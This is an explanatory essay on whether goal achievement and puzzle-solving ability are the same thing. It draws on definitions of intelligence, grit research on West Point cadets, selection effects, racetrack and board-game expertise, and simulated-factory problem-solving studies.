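# Whether achieving goals and solving puzzles are the same ability, with cases of effective but unintelligent agents

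## Two meanings of intelligence and the claim that they are one

Intelligence has two common meanings in research, and people often treat them as the same thing. Researchers in artificial intelligence tend to mean the ability to reach goals in many different settings. Psychologists who measure intelligence in people give them unfamiliar problems and count how many they solve. These may be different abilities, even in people. It is natural to equate them because people who solve more of the problems also tend to do better at school and at work. This is a weaker reason to equate them in machines, whose abilities need not occur together as they do in people.

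### The goal-based definition

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known statement of the AI usage in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). They gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers, and found that these commonly treat intelligence as a property of an individual agent dealing with an environment, relate it to success at some objective, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts to different objectives and environments. They combined these features to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

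An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it in a way usefully described as pursuing a goal. Its environment is everything it acts on and gets feedback from. A program that wins every game of draughts but can do nothing else counts as having little intelligence, because it succeeds in too narrow a range of environments.

Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions contained both meanings of intelligence, but their summary adopted only one. The psychologist W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as the ability "to solve new problems", and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as "the ability to solve hard problems". Neither mentioned the solver's goals. C. L. Burt wanted testers to rule out the effects of a child's zeal and industry, whereas Robert Sternberg included skill at attaining whatever one wants. H. J. Eysenck used separate labels, "Intelligence B" for what shows in real-life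 behaviour and "Intelligence C" for performance on tests.

They defended the choice in a longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which also turns the definition into a formula. They argued that reasoning, planning and abstract thought are implicit in the definition, because an agent without them would do badly in many environments. They treated intelligence as the effect of such capacities and allowed that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect. An agent could therefore count as intelligent even if it achieved its goals by means no psychologist would recognise as thinking.

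### Puzzles, IQ and correlation

The standard example of an unfamiliar problem is an item from Raven's progressive matrices, a test that John Raven developed to depend less on the taker's culture. In the advanced version, as *Development and Validation of a Game-Based Assessment for Complex Problem Solving* describes it, each of 36 items shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom right one missing, and the taker picks the missing figure from eight options. Here is an invented item, in words:

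| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | circle, one dot, underlined | square, two dots, underlined | triangle, three dots, no underline |
| Centre | triangle, one dot, underlined | circle, two dots, no underline | square, three dots, underlined |
| Bottom | square, one dot, no underline | triangle, two dots, underlined | ? |

The grid follows three rules. Every row and every column contains each shape once, so the missing shape is a circle. The dots increase by one from left to right, so it has three. The underline rule is harder. The right-hand figure has an underline when exactly one of the other two figures in its row does, so the answer is a circle with three dots and an underline. Someone who finds only the first two rules has to guess between two circles. According to *Graph Mapping*, the share of people who solve an item falls from 90% to 10% over the course of the advanced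 test, depending partly on the number and kind of rules in the item.

Psychologists call the ability behind this *fluid reasoning*, which *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* defines as identifying underlying rules or patterns in novel situations. They contrast it with *crystallized* intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. Puzzle-solving ability is similarly how well an agent solves new problems from the information given, without special knowledge.

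The condition that the problems be new matters because practice can improve performance on a task without a matching gain in intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe two college students who practised repeating strings of digits from memory. After about 250 hours, the students could repeat 68 and 82 digits, and one later reached 106. A typical adult can repeat about seven. This does not show that the students' intelligence grew tenfold. In other research, training on digits did not improve people's memory even for strings of letters.

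IQ tests combine several kinds of problem, some of which draw on knowledge. Testers convert the raw result to a scale on which the average person scores 100 and, in the usual American version, one standard deviation is 15 points. About two people in a hundred score 130 or higher, which is at least two standard deviations above average. An IQ score gives a person's position among other people, not an amount of anything, so it is awkward to apply to machines. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that a rise from 50 to 55 could be a large improvement for an AI system but look small on the human scale.

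A *correlation coefficient* expresses how closely two measurements go together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise exactly together). People's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average according to Gignac and Szodorai. IQ and similar tests estimate what these scores have in common, here called cognitive ability. Even with a correlation of 0.5, which is substantial, a third of the people in the top half on one test land in the bottom half on the other if both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

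Test scores also correlate with success outside testing. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* lists fluid reasoning among the best predictors of educational achievement, job performance, health and longevity. *The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items and their correlations with working memory* reports that high scorers reach a higher social and financial position on average and have fewer accidents. This is good evidence that the abilities to achieve goals and solve puzzles are correlated in one species, humans, living in societies that select by examination, but it cannot establish that they are the same ability.

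### Two claims in one

If achieving goals and solving puzzles are the same ability, then anything that reliably achieves its goals must be good at puzzles, and anything good at puzzles must achieve its goals. Either of these claims could be true without the other.

A counterexample to the first claim is an *effective but unintelligent agent*, one that reliably reaches its goals but does poorly on novel puzzles. Finding one would not show whether good puzzle-solvers reach their goals. A brilliant puzzle-solver who never gets anything done would refute the second claim, but it could still be true that everyone who gets things done is good at puzzles.

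People who raise examples usually address only one of the claims. Dwarkesh Patel challenges the first in *the mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026) by remarking that the goal-based definition would put heads of government at the top of the scale. Legg and Hutter addressed the second when they warned against giving IQ tests to machines. They wrote that a program could consist of separate routines for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies, and earn a respectable IQ while being "next to useless" at anything else.

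That program is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Its builders knew what kinds of question were coming, and its skill does not extend to unfamiliar puzzles, just as the two students' skill at remembering did not extend to letters. A sound counterexample to the second claim would be a solver that copes with new kinds of puzzle but still fails to achieve its goals. Some people may fit that description. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's intelligence and how far they typically engage in intellectual activity, and conclude that some people who test well do not consistently apply their intelligence. Others may apply it and find that it isn't enough. Magnus Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, argues that IQ captures only some cognitive abilities, and that cognitive abilities are only part of what lets people achieve their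 goals.

One sound counterexample is enough to refute a claim that uses the word "must". Chen uses a weaker standard for a good test, under which whoever does better on it should, other things being equal, also be *likely* to do better in similar real-world settings. A single counterexample does little to weaken a claim about what is likely, which is all that the human correlations ever supported.

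### Is it true by definition that intelligence helps?

Whether counterexamples are possible depends on the chosen definition of intelligence. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Linch Zhang debated this in June 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments under Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

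Zhang began by noting that Ngo had credited Legg with defining intelligence as doing well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, when Legg's actual definition was achieving goals in a wide range of environments. Zhang thought the first was closer to what people mean by human intelligence and the second closer to what they mean by machine intelligence. Zhang's example was a child who completes Raven's matrices with no particular interest in doing so. The child plainly has the ability, but it is hard to name a goal of the child's that the answers serve.

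Ngo replied that he had meant only to rephrase. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment contains the goal, as a reward, so each environment amounts to a task. The environment also contains the agent's body, so he had added "cognitive" to avoid implying that a physically stronger agent is more intelligent.

Zhang hadn't known about the reward and partly conceded the point, then asked whether being smarter could ever worsen an agent's prospects, leaving bad luck aside. Ngo said it could. Omega, the all-powerful being of philosophers' thought experiments, might penalise smart agents, or an agent's success might rise and fall as it works out one important consideration after another. Zhang illustrated the second possibility with numbers. Suppose that in every environment the simplest reasoning leads to action A, worth 10 units, somewhat deeper reasoning leads to B, worth −10, and the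 deepest leads to C, worth 20. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the agent that chooses B is then less intelligent than the agent that chooses A, even if its reasoning is far more sophisticated.

Ngo realised that he had been thinking of single environments, where a smart agent can do worse. He agreed with Zhang's ranking when all environments are considered. If extra thinking seems to make an agent do worse, either someone has chosen contrived environments or the thinking really does harm, in which case we should say that it made the agent less intelligent.

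It bothered Zhang that the outcome-based definition makes intelligence good for its owner in principle, whatever the facts. Zhang expected smarter agents to do better in practice, but wanted that to be a hypothesis that evidence could overturn. Situations with several agents test the definition in a less contrived way than Omega does. An agent that can prove it is dumber sometimes wins more trust, and it seems odd to insist that this agent is smarter on some deeper level. Ngo liked the example. Both leaned towards defining intelligence by cognitive processes such as planning and abstraction, Ngo more firmly. Ngo thought such a definition would be more insightful even if it ranked every possible agent exactly as the outcome-based one does, while Zhang cared about the agents that the two definitions would rank differently.

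There is a decent case for including success in the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could apply to a fly, a dog or a chatbot, and any list of mental abilities drawn from people is likely to favour minds like ours. Such lists also become outdated, since mental arithmetic once looked like a hallmark of intelligence and is now trivial for a machine. Results can be observed in any agent. Legg and Hutter would not care if an agent did well everywhere by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. But trying a vast number of possible solutions might work eventually without much intelligence, so their definition favours agents that learn quickly. It penalises a mindless method only for being slow, so the table, which answers at once, is not penalised.

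The argument for defining intelligence without reference to success is that "intelligent agents succeed" is then a substantive claim. If the definition includes success, any agent that does well across enough environments is intelligent, and "effective but unintelligent" is a contradiction. But a definition that leaves success out must specify which processes count as intelligent. Ngo did not yet have an answer in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview in which he said that "we just don't understand" general intelligence. Test scores can stand in for an answer among humans, but Chen doubts that anyone can tell whether the correlations behind them would hold for other kinds of mind.

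Gignac and Szodorai take an intermediate position, defining intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal. They fault Legg and Hutter for requiring neither novelty nor maximal capacity. They count success at something an agent has trained for as achievement or expertise rather than intelligence.

The safest way to find out whether an agent can have one ability without the other is to name them separately and then check. *Goal achievement* is how reliably an agent brings about the outcomes it aims at, however it does so. Chen recounts a precedent from the history of probability. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap concluded that scholars arguing over the word "probability" had two concepts in mind, the degree to which evidence confirms a statement and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. Chen hopes that intelligence will turn out differently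 and that one definition can serve for people and machines.

### What would count as a counterexample

Four questions make very different cases comparable:

1. What is the goal, and how reliably does the agent reach it?
2. How well does the agent do on novel puzzles?
3. What does the work instead of puzzle-solving?
4. Where does that stop working?

The third question is meant to exclude counterexamples in which the puzzle-solving happens outside the agent. An agent that follows a clever adviser's instructions may be very bad at puzzles, but the adviser has solved them for it. The fourth question concerns the "wide range of environments" in Legg and Hutter's definition. An agent whose method fails as soon as conditions change can refute the claim that reaching a goal takes puzzle-solving, but it is not a counterexample to their definition, which would give it a low score.

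A counterexample to the first claim must involve an agent that actually exists. This rules out the giant table and Omega's victims, though they are useful for testing definitions. The agent must also be able to fail at its goal, because if we define the goal as whatever happened, everything succeeds. Finally, the agent must succeed reliably. If enough people buy lottery tickets, someone wins, and only a record of repeated attempts can show whether the winner's method works or the winner was lucky.

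The last condition, poor performance on puzzles, is the hardest to check. Many agents have never taken a test, and some couldn't take one. Where scores exist, whether they count as poor depends on the comparison group, since a person can come last in a highly selected group and still score higher than most of the population.

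## West Point cadets: persistence and test scores

Some people get a lot done without seeming especially clever, which suggests that determined people tend to do badly on the kind of problem used in intelligence tests. Records from West Point, the US military academy that trains about a sixth of the Army's new officers each year, appear to support this idea. Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, studied 11,258 cadets who entered over ten years and found that those with more cognitive ability tended to have less grit.

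The psychologist Angela Duckworth uses *grit* to mean passion and perseverance in pursuit of long-term goals. According to Pattillo, in *Study on Army cadets suggests "grit" matters more than previously thought*, the cadets filled in a 12-item grit questionnaire in their first week of training, rating how well statements such as "Setbacks don't discourage me" described them. The researchers measured cognitive ability using the standard academic test scores in the cadets' admission records. They measured physical ability using a fitness assessment that every applicant must take, made up of timed exercises such as pull-ups and a mile run.

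These measures only roughly match persistence and puzzle-solving ability. About half of the grit scale measures persistence, meaning continued attempts at a goal after failures. The other half measures consistency of interest, with statements such as "I often set a goal but later choose to pursue a different one", so someone who works hard at one project after another gets a middling score. The academic tests draw on schooling as well as reasoning. Duckworth's team used them as a measure of cognitive ability, while Wetzler, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Mindset about Talent Moderates the Effect of Grit on Academic Performance*, used the same kind of score as a measure of prior academic achievement. A cadet may score poorly because of difficulty with unfamiliar problems or because of poor maths teaching.

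### Grades, initiation and graduation

Cognitive ability was the best predictor of the cadets' academic and military grades. Grit and physical ability better predicted whether a cadet completed Beast Barracks, a six-week initiation of physical and mental strain, and whether the cadet graduated four years later. Michael Matthews, a West Point professor who co-wrote the paper, told Pattillo that the mix of attributes behind success depends on what one is trying to predict.

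Wetzler and colleagues give detailed figures on grades for one class, the class of 2019. They estimated how many standard deviations higher a cadet's grades were when one trait was one standard deviation higher and the others stayed the same. For first-semester grades, the figure was 0.63 for entrance exams, 0.11 for grit and 0.09 for fitness. For final grades, it was 0.61 for the exams and 0.09 for grit, and fitness no longer made a reliable difference. Exam scores therefore predicted final grades almost as well as they predicted first-semester grades, at least among the cadets who stayed long enough to have final grades.

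The small link between grit and better grades appeared only among cadets who thought of talent as fixed. Among those who thought that talent can grow, it was too weak to distinguish from zero. This counts against the researchers' own suggestion that high grit and a belief in growth might be an especially good combination.

Very gritty cadets are only slightly more likely than average to complete West Point's initiation, because nearly everyone completes it. Spokane Public Radio's *Angela Duckworth responds to a new critique of grit* (2016) reports the psychologist Marcus Credé's point that 95% of all cadets finished, against 98% of the grittiest. Earlier research had led to the claim that very gritty cadets were 99% more likely to finish, but the 99% was the increase in their odds of finishing. A 95% chance means odds of 19 to 1, and nearly doubling those odds gives about 38 to 1, or a 97%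 chance. Duckworth agreed that she should have described the result in terms of odds. The effect is still respectable for a short questionnaire, since the grittiest cadets dropped out less than half as often as cadets overall (2% against 5%).

Persistence can matter more in tougher courses. *The grit effect* examines a 24-day selection course for the Army's special forces, from which about half of the candidates withdraw voluntarily. Grittier candidates were more likely to finish, after the researchers accounted for intelligence and fitness. West Point's graduation rate falls between the two. In one class covered by *The relationship between grit, resilience and physical activity*, a review of earlier research, 1,046 of the 1,310 cadets who entered graduated, or 80%.

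*Early predictors of successful military careers among West Point cadets* (Spain, Lin and Young, 2020) followed 5,505 graduates who stayed in the Army long enough to be considered for early promotion to major. Their military grades as cadets predicted early promotion and selection for battalion command considerably better than cognitive ability or academic performance did, even 16 years later. Cognitive ability may still have contributed indirectly by helping cadets earn those grades, since it was the strongest predictor of military grades in the 2019 study.

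### How selection can create a negative correlation

The negative correlation between grit and test scores is small. Wetzler and colleagues measured it at −0.09 in the class of 2019. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 cadets in the top half on the exam are in the bottom half on grit, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. But even a small negative correlation is surprising if ability and determination both help people succeed. Dean, a psychologist who blogs about research, suggests that smarter people may have less determination because they face fewer challenges.

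Another possible explanation is how West Point selected these cadets. In a simplified example, 100 people apply to an academy. Half are good at puzzles, half are persistent, and the two traits are unrelated. The academy admits anyone with at least one of the traits.

| | Persistent | Not persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Good at puzzles | 25, admitted | 25, admitted |
| Poor at puzzles | 25, admitted | 25, rejected |

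Among the applicants, half of the good puzzle-solvers and half of the poor ones are persistent. Among the 75 who get in, half of the good puzzle-solvers are persistent, but all of the poor ones are, because persistence got them in. Someone who met only the students might wrongly conclude that being good at puzzles makes people less persistent.

The correlation among the students can be calculated by scoring each trait as 1 if a student has it and 0 if not. Two-thirds of the students have each trait, and one-third have both. The covariance is the share with both traits minus the product of the separate shares, or 1/3 − (2/3 × 2/3) = −1/9. Each trait has a variance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −0.5, compared with zero among the applicants. Statisticians call this selection effect Berkson's paradox.

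No real academy uses such a crude rule, but a softer rule pushes the correlation in the same direction. West Point did not have applicants' grit scores, because cadets filled in the questionnaire after they arrived. It could still have selected for persistence indirectly, since persistence helps people build a good record at school or in sport.

The correlation is weaker or absent among people in general, as we would expect if selection explains it. Credé, Tynan and Harms, in *Much ado about grit* (2016), combined 584 results from 88 samples totaling 66,807 people. Lechner, Danner and Rammstedt, in *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* (2019), report the resulting estimate for grit and cognitive ability as 0.05, practically no relation. They also note that research on grit relies mostly on small and often highly selective samples, such as West Point recruits and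 spelling-bee contestants. Selection may therefore have lowered this estimate too, and the true population figure could be somewhat higher.

Fitness scores from the class of 2019 fit the selection account less well. West Point tests applicants directly on academic work and fitness, so selection should lower the correlation between those two at least as much as it lowers the one between exam scores and grit. Duckworth's team found a negative correlation between cognitive and physical ability over the ten years, but in the class of 2019, exam and fitness scores had a slight positive correlation of 0.08. Perhaps the two go together more among applicants, or the academy's standards changed. Selection is still the most likely reason for the link between high exam scores and low grit, but nobody can confirm it without data on the applicants who didn't get in.

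The everyday impression that determined people aren't clever could arise in the same way. People mostly hear about those who have succeeded at something, and those who lack both ability and determination rarely succeed. So among successful people, the less able tend to be more determined, even if the two traits are unrelated in the general population.

West Point cadets are also not an example of effective but unintelligent agents. The average entrance score in the class of 2019 was 1,325 on the SAT, an American university admission test with a scale from 400 to 1,600. A cadet two standard deviations below that average would still have scored about 1,100, so gritty cadets with low scores are low only in comparison with other cadets. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a closer example from research by Light and Nencka on a nationally representative sample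 of adults. In that sample, grit was associated with more education among people of low cognitive ability but not among those of average ability, as we would expect if persistence can partly make up for weak puzzle-solving.

### What cognitive ability predicts elsewhere

Early on, Duckworth publicly claimed that grit predicted much more than who would finish a training course. Nautilus' *The weak case for grit* quotes her as telling *The New York Times* that her measure "beats the pants off I.Q., SAT scores, physical fitness" and much else at predicting success "in some situations". But in *Grit* (2007), the paper that introduced the scale, grit accounted for an average of only 4% of the variance in success, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. Credé and colleagues later estimated the correlation between grit and academic performance at 0.18. Spokane Public Radio compares this with 0.50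 for SAT scores.

The weakness may lie partly in the grit scale. According to Lechner and colleagues, Credé's team found that the perseverance half still predicted academic performance after they allowed for conscientiousness, a standard personality trait that includes being organised and hard-working, but the half about consistent interests and the full score did not. *The keys to success*, a 2026 paper on special forces selection, acknowledges a continuing dispute over whether grit adds anything to ordinary personality tests. This matters little to the question of whether achieving goals and solving puzzles are the same ability, because persistence could be important whatever it is called.

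In broader samples, cognitive ability has predicted success much better than grit. *In a Representative Sample Grit Has a Negligible Effect* (Zisman and Ganzach, 2020) compared the two in a national survey of Americans. deBoer's *Grit or the moralists fable about education* quotes its finding that intelligence contributes 48 to 90 times more than grit to educational success. If those figures compare variance explained, which is the square of a correlation, then the correlation for intelligence is only 7 to 10 times the correlation for grit.

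Zisman and Ganzach then tested a 2016 conclusion, from a team including the Nobel-winning economist James Heckman, that personality generally predicts important life outcomes better than IQ does. Their 2022 paper, *The claim that personality is more important than intelligence*, used five American surveys and one German one. It measured personality by the "Big Five" traits: conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, openness and emotional stability. The figures below show the average share of the variance in each outcome explained by intelligence and, separately, by the five traits combined.

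| Outcome | Intelligence | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 23.2% | 5.3% |
| School grades | 22.9% | 2.4% |
| Pay | 8.0% | 4.0% |

Intelligence predicted every outcome better than personality did, but its advantage was much smaller for pay than for schooling. In one survey, of people who had left Wisconsin high schools in 1957, personality predicted pay better, but not after the researchers adjusted for sex. If intelligence accounts for 8% of the variation in pay, the correlation between the two is about 0.28. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 41 of every 100 people in the top half for intelligence are in the bottom half for pay.

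Zisman and Ganzach do not conclude that intelligence matters more for success than personality does. Intelligence tests measure what people can do, while personality questionnaires record how people see themselves, or how they want others to see them. In *Does grit protect against the adverse effects of depression on academic achievement?* (2023), Kilgore, Collins and colleagues found signs of this among 520 American students. Higher grit scores went with better grades only among students who showed little tendency to describe themselves in flattering terms.

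Judging persistence by what people have done may work better. Lechner and colleagues describe a study in which observers rated new teachers' grit from their résumés. The ratings predicted which teachers would last the school year and which ones their supervisors would rate as effective, while SAT scores and college grades predicted neither. Lechner and colleagues also surveyed 2,246 German workers, who rated their own grit. Those ratings predicted income and job prestige, but only about a third as strongly as cognitive ability did.

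The size of cognitive ability's advantage in predicting job performance depends on how researchers correct for selection. Employers tend to hire able people, so ability varies less among a firm's staff than among its applicants, which usually weakens the correlation between ability and performance. Psychologists therefore adjust the correlation upwards, and for years the standard estimate was 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31. They argued that most of the studies had tested existing staff, whom employers had not hired on the basis of the test, and that the usual adjustment was too large for such groups. Other psychologists, including Oh, Le and Roth, replied that employers select for ability even when they don't use a test, so leaving out the adjustment makes the estimate too low. A correlation of 0.51 means that ability accounts for about a quarter of the variation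 in performance, and 0.31 means about a tenth.

Grades, pay and supervisors' ratings measure success by other people's standards. In *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) asked people how far they had achieved their own biggest goals in life. When participants were split into three bands by IQ, the correlation between IQ and their answers was −0.12 within the lowest band, −0.02 within the middle and 0.04 within the highest. On its face, this is the best evidence so far that achieving goals and solving puzzles are different abilities in people.

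This evidence is weaker than it looks, because splitting people into bands narrows the range of IQ in each and so shrinks the correlations. Even income, which correlates with intelligence in the national surveys, had correlations with IQ between −0.04 and 0.08 within these bands. More intelligent people may also set harder goals, so two people of different intelligence could be equally satisfied after achieving very different things.

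### Effort on the test

The studies so far treat test scores as a measure of ability and questionnaires as a measure of determination. But people can also try hard at a test or give up on it, so a bored or indifferent test-taker may do badly on puzzles they could have solved.

Duckworth and colleagues point out in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2011) that people who think they did well on a test may say afterwards that they tried hard, so asking them does not settle how much effort affects scores. To avoid this problem, the team combined experiments in which only some participants received an incentive for doing well on an IQ test. Incentives raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points, and by more among people who had started with lower scores. In a separate study, observers watched videos of boys taking an IQ test and rated how hard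 each was trying. After the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the boys' IQ scores were weaker predictors of how their lives turned out, especially outside education.

The 10-point figure is probably much too high. Some of the results behind it came from Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who later pleaded guilty to submitting false data in other research. In 2022 Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported three randomised experiments with 1,201 adults. The rewards had no statistically significant effect in any of them, and the combined estimate was 0.17 standard deviations, about 2.5 IQ points. The participants were volunteers, so the experiments are weaker evidence about people who take a test because a school or a court has told them to.

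Effort cannot explain why grittier cadets had lower exam scores. The exams decided whether they got into West Point, so they had reason to try, and if grit makes people try harder on tests too, it should raise their scores. Effort could still explain some other apparent cases of effective but unintelligent people. Someone who pursues their own goals tirelessly may see no point in a page of shape puzzles and get a low score because they didn't try.

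### Able people who do not follow through

The opposite case is a person who solves unfamiliar problems easily but gets little done. Philosophers use *weakness of will* for acting against one's own judgement of what is best, as when a student decides to revise, still thinks the decision is right, and watches television instead. A good puzzle-solver who does this is a counterexample to the claim that good puzzle-solvers must achieve their goals. Someone who never wanted to pass the exam is not a counterexample, because they have not failed at a goal of their own.

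The Daily Pennsylvanian (2019) reports that the cadets with the highest cognitive and physical ability were less likely to graduate from West Point. Some may have given up on something they still wanted. Others may have had attractive offers elsewhere and changed their minds, which would be a sensible use of their abilities. Records of dropouts rarely distinguish between these cases.

Tang and colleagues tried to separate wanting a goal from persisting at it. They asked 549 Finnish pupils aged 14 to 16 to write down an academic goal, say how committed they were to it, and fill in a grit questionnaire. About 17% were both highly committed and highly persistent, and this group had the best grades, even after the researchers allowed for conscientiousness and family finances. They argue that grit cannot improve a pupil's maths grade if the pupil doesn't care about maths, and cite a study of student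 athletes who had plenty of grit in sport but much less at school.

Commitment and persistence were also unstable. More than a third of the pupils in the top group had left it a year later. Low mood may be one reason people stop pursuing a goal. In the study by Kilgore and colleagues, students with more symptoms of depression had lower grades, and grit did not protect them. The researchers suggest that repeated disappointment can lead people to avoid goals they once found rewarding.

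Neither study measured puzzle-solving, so they do not show how many able people fail in this way. But they identify things a person can lose without getting worse at puzzles. Better puzzle-solving would not help a pupil who wants a good grade and could solve every problem on the maths paper, but cannot start revising.

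## Racetrack experts and simulated factories

Long practice may be another substitute for puzzle-solving. A mechanic who has heard the same rattle a hundred times knows the cause at once, while a newcomer has to work it out. If practice can replace puzzle-solving in this way, intelligence tests should predict success poorly among experts in a field and better among newcomers.

### Forecasting odds at the racetrack

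The best-known evidence from a familiar field is Ceci and Liker's *A Day at the Races* (1986), which studied regular racegoers' skill at handicapping, or judging the relative chances of the horses in a race. According to a reader's comment on the personal finance site HumbleDollar (2023), the racegoers forecast the odds a day ahead, and the researchers compared these forecasts with the actual odds.

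American racetracks generally calculate odds from the bets, so the more money people put on a horse, the less each winning bet on it pays. Forecasting odds therefore means forecasting how other people will bet. Someone could be very good at this and still lose money, because the track keeps a share of every bet. If racegoers' goal is to make money, the forecasting task measures a skill they need rather than how often they succeed.

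Ceci and Liker concluded that regular racegoers use extremely complex reasoning that combines many variables. This is hard because the variables interact, so the importance of one fact depends on others. For example, a slow time in the last race might matter much less if the horse had to run wide around every bend than if it had a clear run against weak rivals. Someone who gave each fact a fixed number of points and added them up would miss this.

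IQ seemed unrelated to expertise. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald report in *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (2019) that the 14 experts in the study had an average IQ of 100.8 and the 16 non-experts 99.3.

Two other psychologists, Detterman and Spry, reanalysed the data in 1988, looking within each group at how often people correctly identified the top horse. Experts with higher IQs tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.35, while non-experts with higher IQs tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.25. After a correction for unreliable measurement, the figures became 0.59 and −0.42.

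The groups are too small to support either conclusion. With 14 people, an observed correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, and the non-experts' figure is compatible with anything from about −0.7 to 0.3. Measurement error also weakens correlations, so psychologists correct for it by dividing the observed figure by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A correction from 0.35 to 0.59 implies a product of only about 0.35. IQ scores are usually quite stable, so most of the variation in top-horse scores within each group was probably noise. Everyone in the expert group was also good at handicapping by definition, which left little variation for IQ to explain.

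So the study provides little evidence about whether IQ helps experts. It is better evidence that people can become experts without a high IQ. The average expert is not an effective but unintelligent agent, since an IQ of 101 is ordinary. The individual racegoers with low IQs whom Ceci and Liker mention are better candidates, and any of them would qualify if their forecasts were good year after year.

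The psychologist Hunt (1995) lists Ceci and Liker's racetrack paper among works that draw a much broader conclusion, that IQ has little to do with life outside a few narrow academic settings. Hunt adds that some of the people who wrote these works had since recanted, and cites a 1994 publication that Ceci co-wrote.

In *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report that the kind of knowledge racetrack experts have does not carry over to unfamiliar situations until somebody points out the similarities. Noticing that a new problem has the same structure as an old one is a large part of solving a puzzle, so whoever points them out does much of the puzzle-solving.

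For practice to help, the task must also have regular patterns to learn. *Effects of expertise on football betting* compared experts and non-experts at predicting ten international matches. The experts were no better at predicting the scores. None of them got more than seven of the ten results right, and no participant got more than eight. One lucky goal can decide a football match, and experience doesn't help anyone predict it. Racetrack odds are probably easier to forecast because they depend on the opinions of thousands of bettors, who mostly have the same information as the expert.

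### Chess, Go and music

There is more data on board games than on the racetrack, and it raises a similar puzzle about experts. Hambrick and colleagues describe an analysis that combined 19 studies of chess players and found an average correlation of 0.22 between cognitive ability and skill. Measures specific to chess correlate much more strongly with skill, at 0.68 in one study. Fluid reasoning correlated with skill at 0.33 among unranked players but only 0.10 among ranked ones, as we would expect if skill gradually comes to depend more on practice. But the drop could also come from age, since nearly all of the unranked players were young and nearly all of the ranked ones were adults, or from the different ways researchers measured the two groups' skill.

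Go players come closer to being effective but unintelligent. In two brain-imaging studies in Korea, where the game is called Baduk, groups of 16 and 17 elite players had average IQs of 93.2 and 93.1, about 8 points below those of the comparison groups. Both differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the players had about a year less education on average, which may have lowered their scores. An IQ of 93 is also higher than that of about a third of the population. Still, few people would have guessed that elite players of such a difficult game would score below average.

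In a study of 263 Go players, those with better fluid reasoning were somewhat better at choosing the best move in positions the researchers gave them, with an average correlation of 0.27. But fluid reasoning had no reliable correlation with the players' actual rank, even though rank correlated strongly (0.71) with choosing good moves. Hambrick and colleagues' explanation is that the test used positions the players had never seen, whereas a skilled player in a real game can steer towards familiar ones. If they are right, part of a Go player's expertise is avoiding the unfamiliar puzzles that fluid reasoning helps to solve.

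Ability still matters among people who have practised a lot, however. In one study of pianists, deliberate practice accounted for 45% of the variance in how well they sight-read music. Working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind despite distractions, accounted for another 7.4%, and it helped heavily practised pianists as much as others. In a study of 155 students who played poker, knowledge of the game accounted for about 36% of the variance in skill and working memory for a further 7%. There was again no sign that memory mattered less to the more knowledgeable players.

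In both cases, a person with a weaker memory could overtake someone with a better one by practising more, but between two people who had practised equally, the one with the better memory would still tend to win. Hambrick and colleagues consider the evidence from games and music too thin to settle whether ability matters less as people become expert. They find the evidence from ordinary jobs much stronger, and in those jobs cognitive ability still predicts performance even among workers with long experience.

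### Running a town for the first time

Practice cannot help people much in a system they have never seen. In the mid-1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and colleagues began using computer simulations to study how people cope with such systems. They called the subject *complex problem solving*. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, describe the most ambitious early simulation, a small town called Lohhausen with more than 2,000 variables. Students with no special training spent ten hours playing the mayor for ten simulated years.

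A smaller simulation, the Tailorshop, became the most popular. The participant runs a shirt factory and each month sets variables such as the price of a shirt, the number of employees and their wages. According to *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, these choices affect other variables, including sales, production and the workers' motivation. The goal is to improve the business over a year, which can include improving its assets, profitability and reputation. In *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) used a version with 27 variables, of which participants controlled ten and the computer calculated the rest.

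In the Tailorshop, a participant who cuts wages to save money also reduces the number of shirts the factory makes, because production depends partly on the workers' motivation, and motivation depends on wages. Nothing on the screen explains this connection. A participant who also raised the price of shirts that month will find it hard to tell which decision hurt the business. Changing one thing at a time would make this easier, but trying each of the ten controls once would take ten of the twelve months. Meanwhile, the factory's circumstances change whether or not the participant does anything.

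An ordinary test problem gives the solver all the information, doesn't change while they work, and has one right answer, so it has none of these difficulties. Dörner and other pioneers argued that such tests measure only "test intelligence" and poorly predict how people handle real problems.

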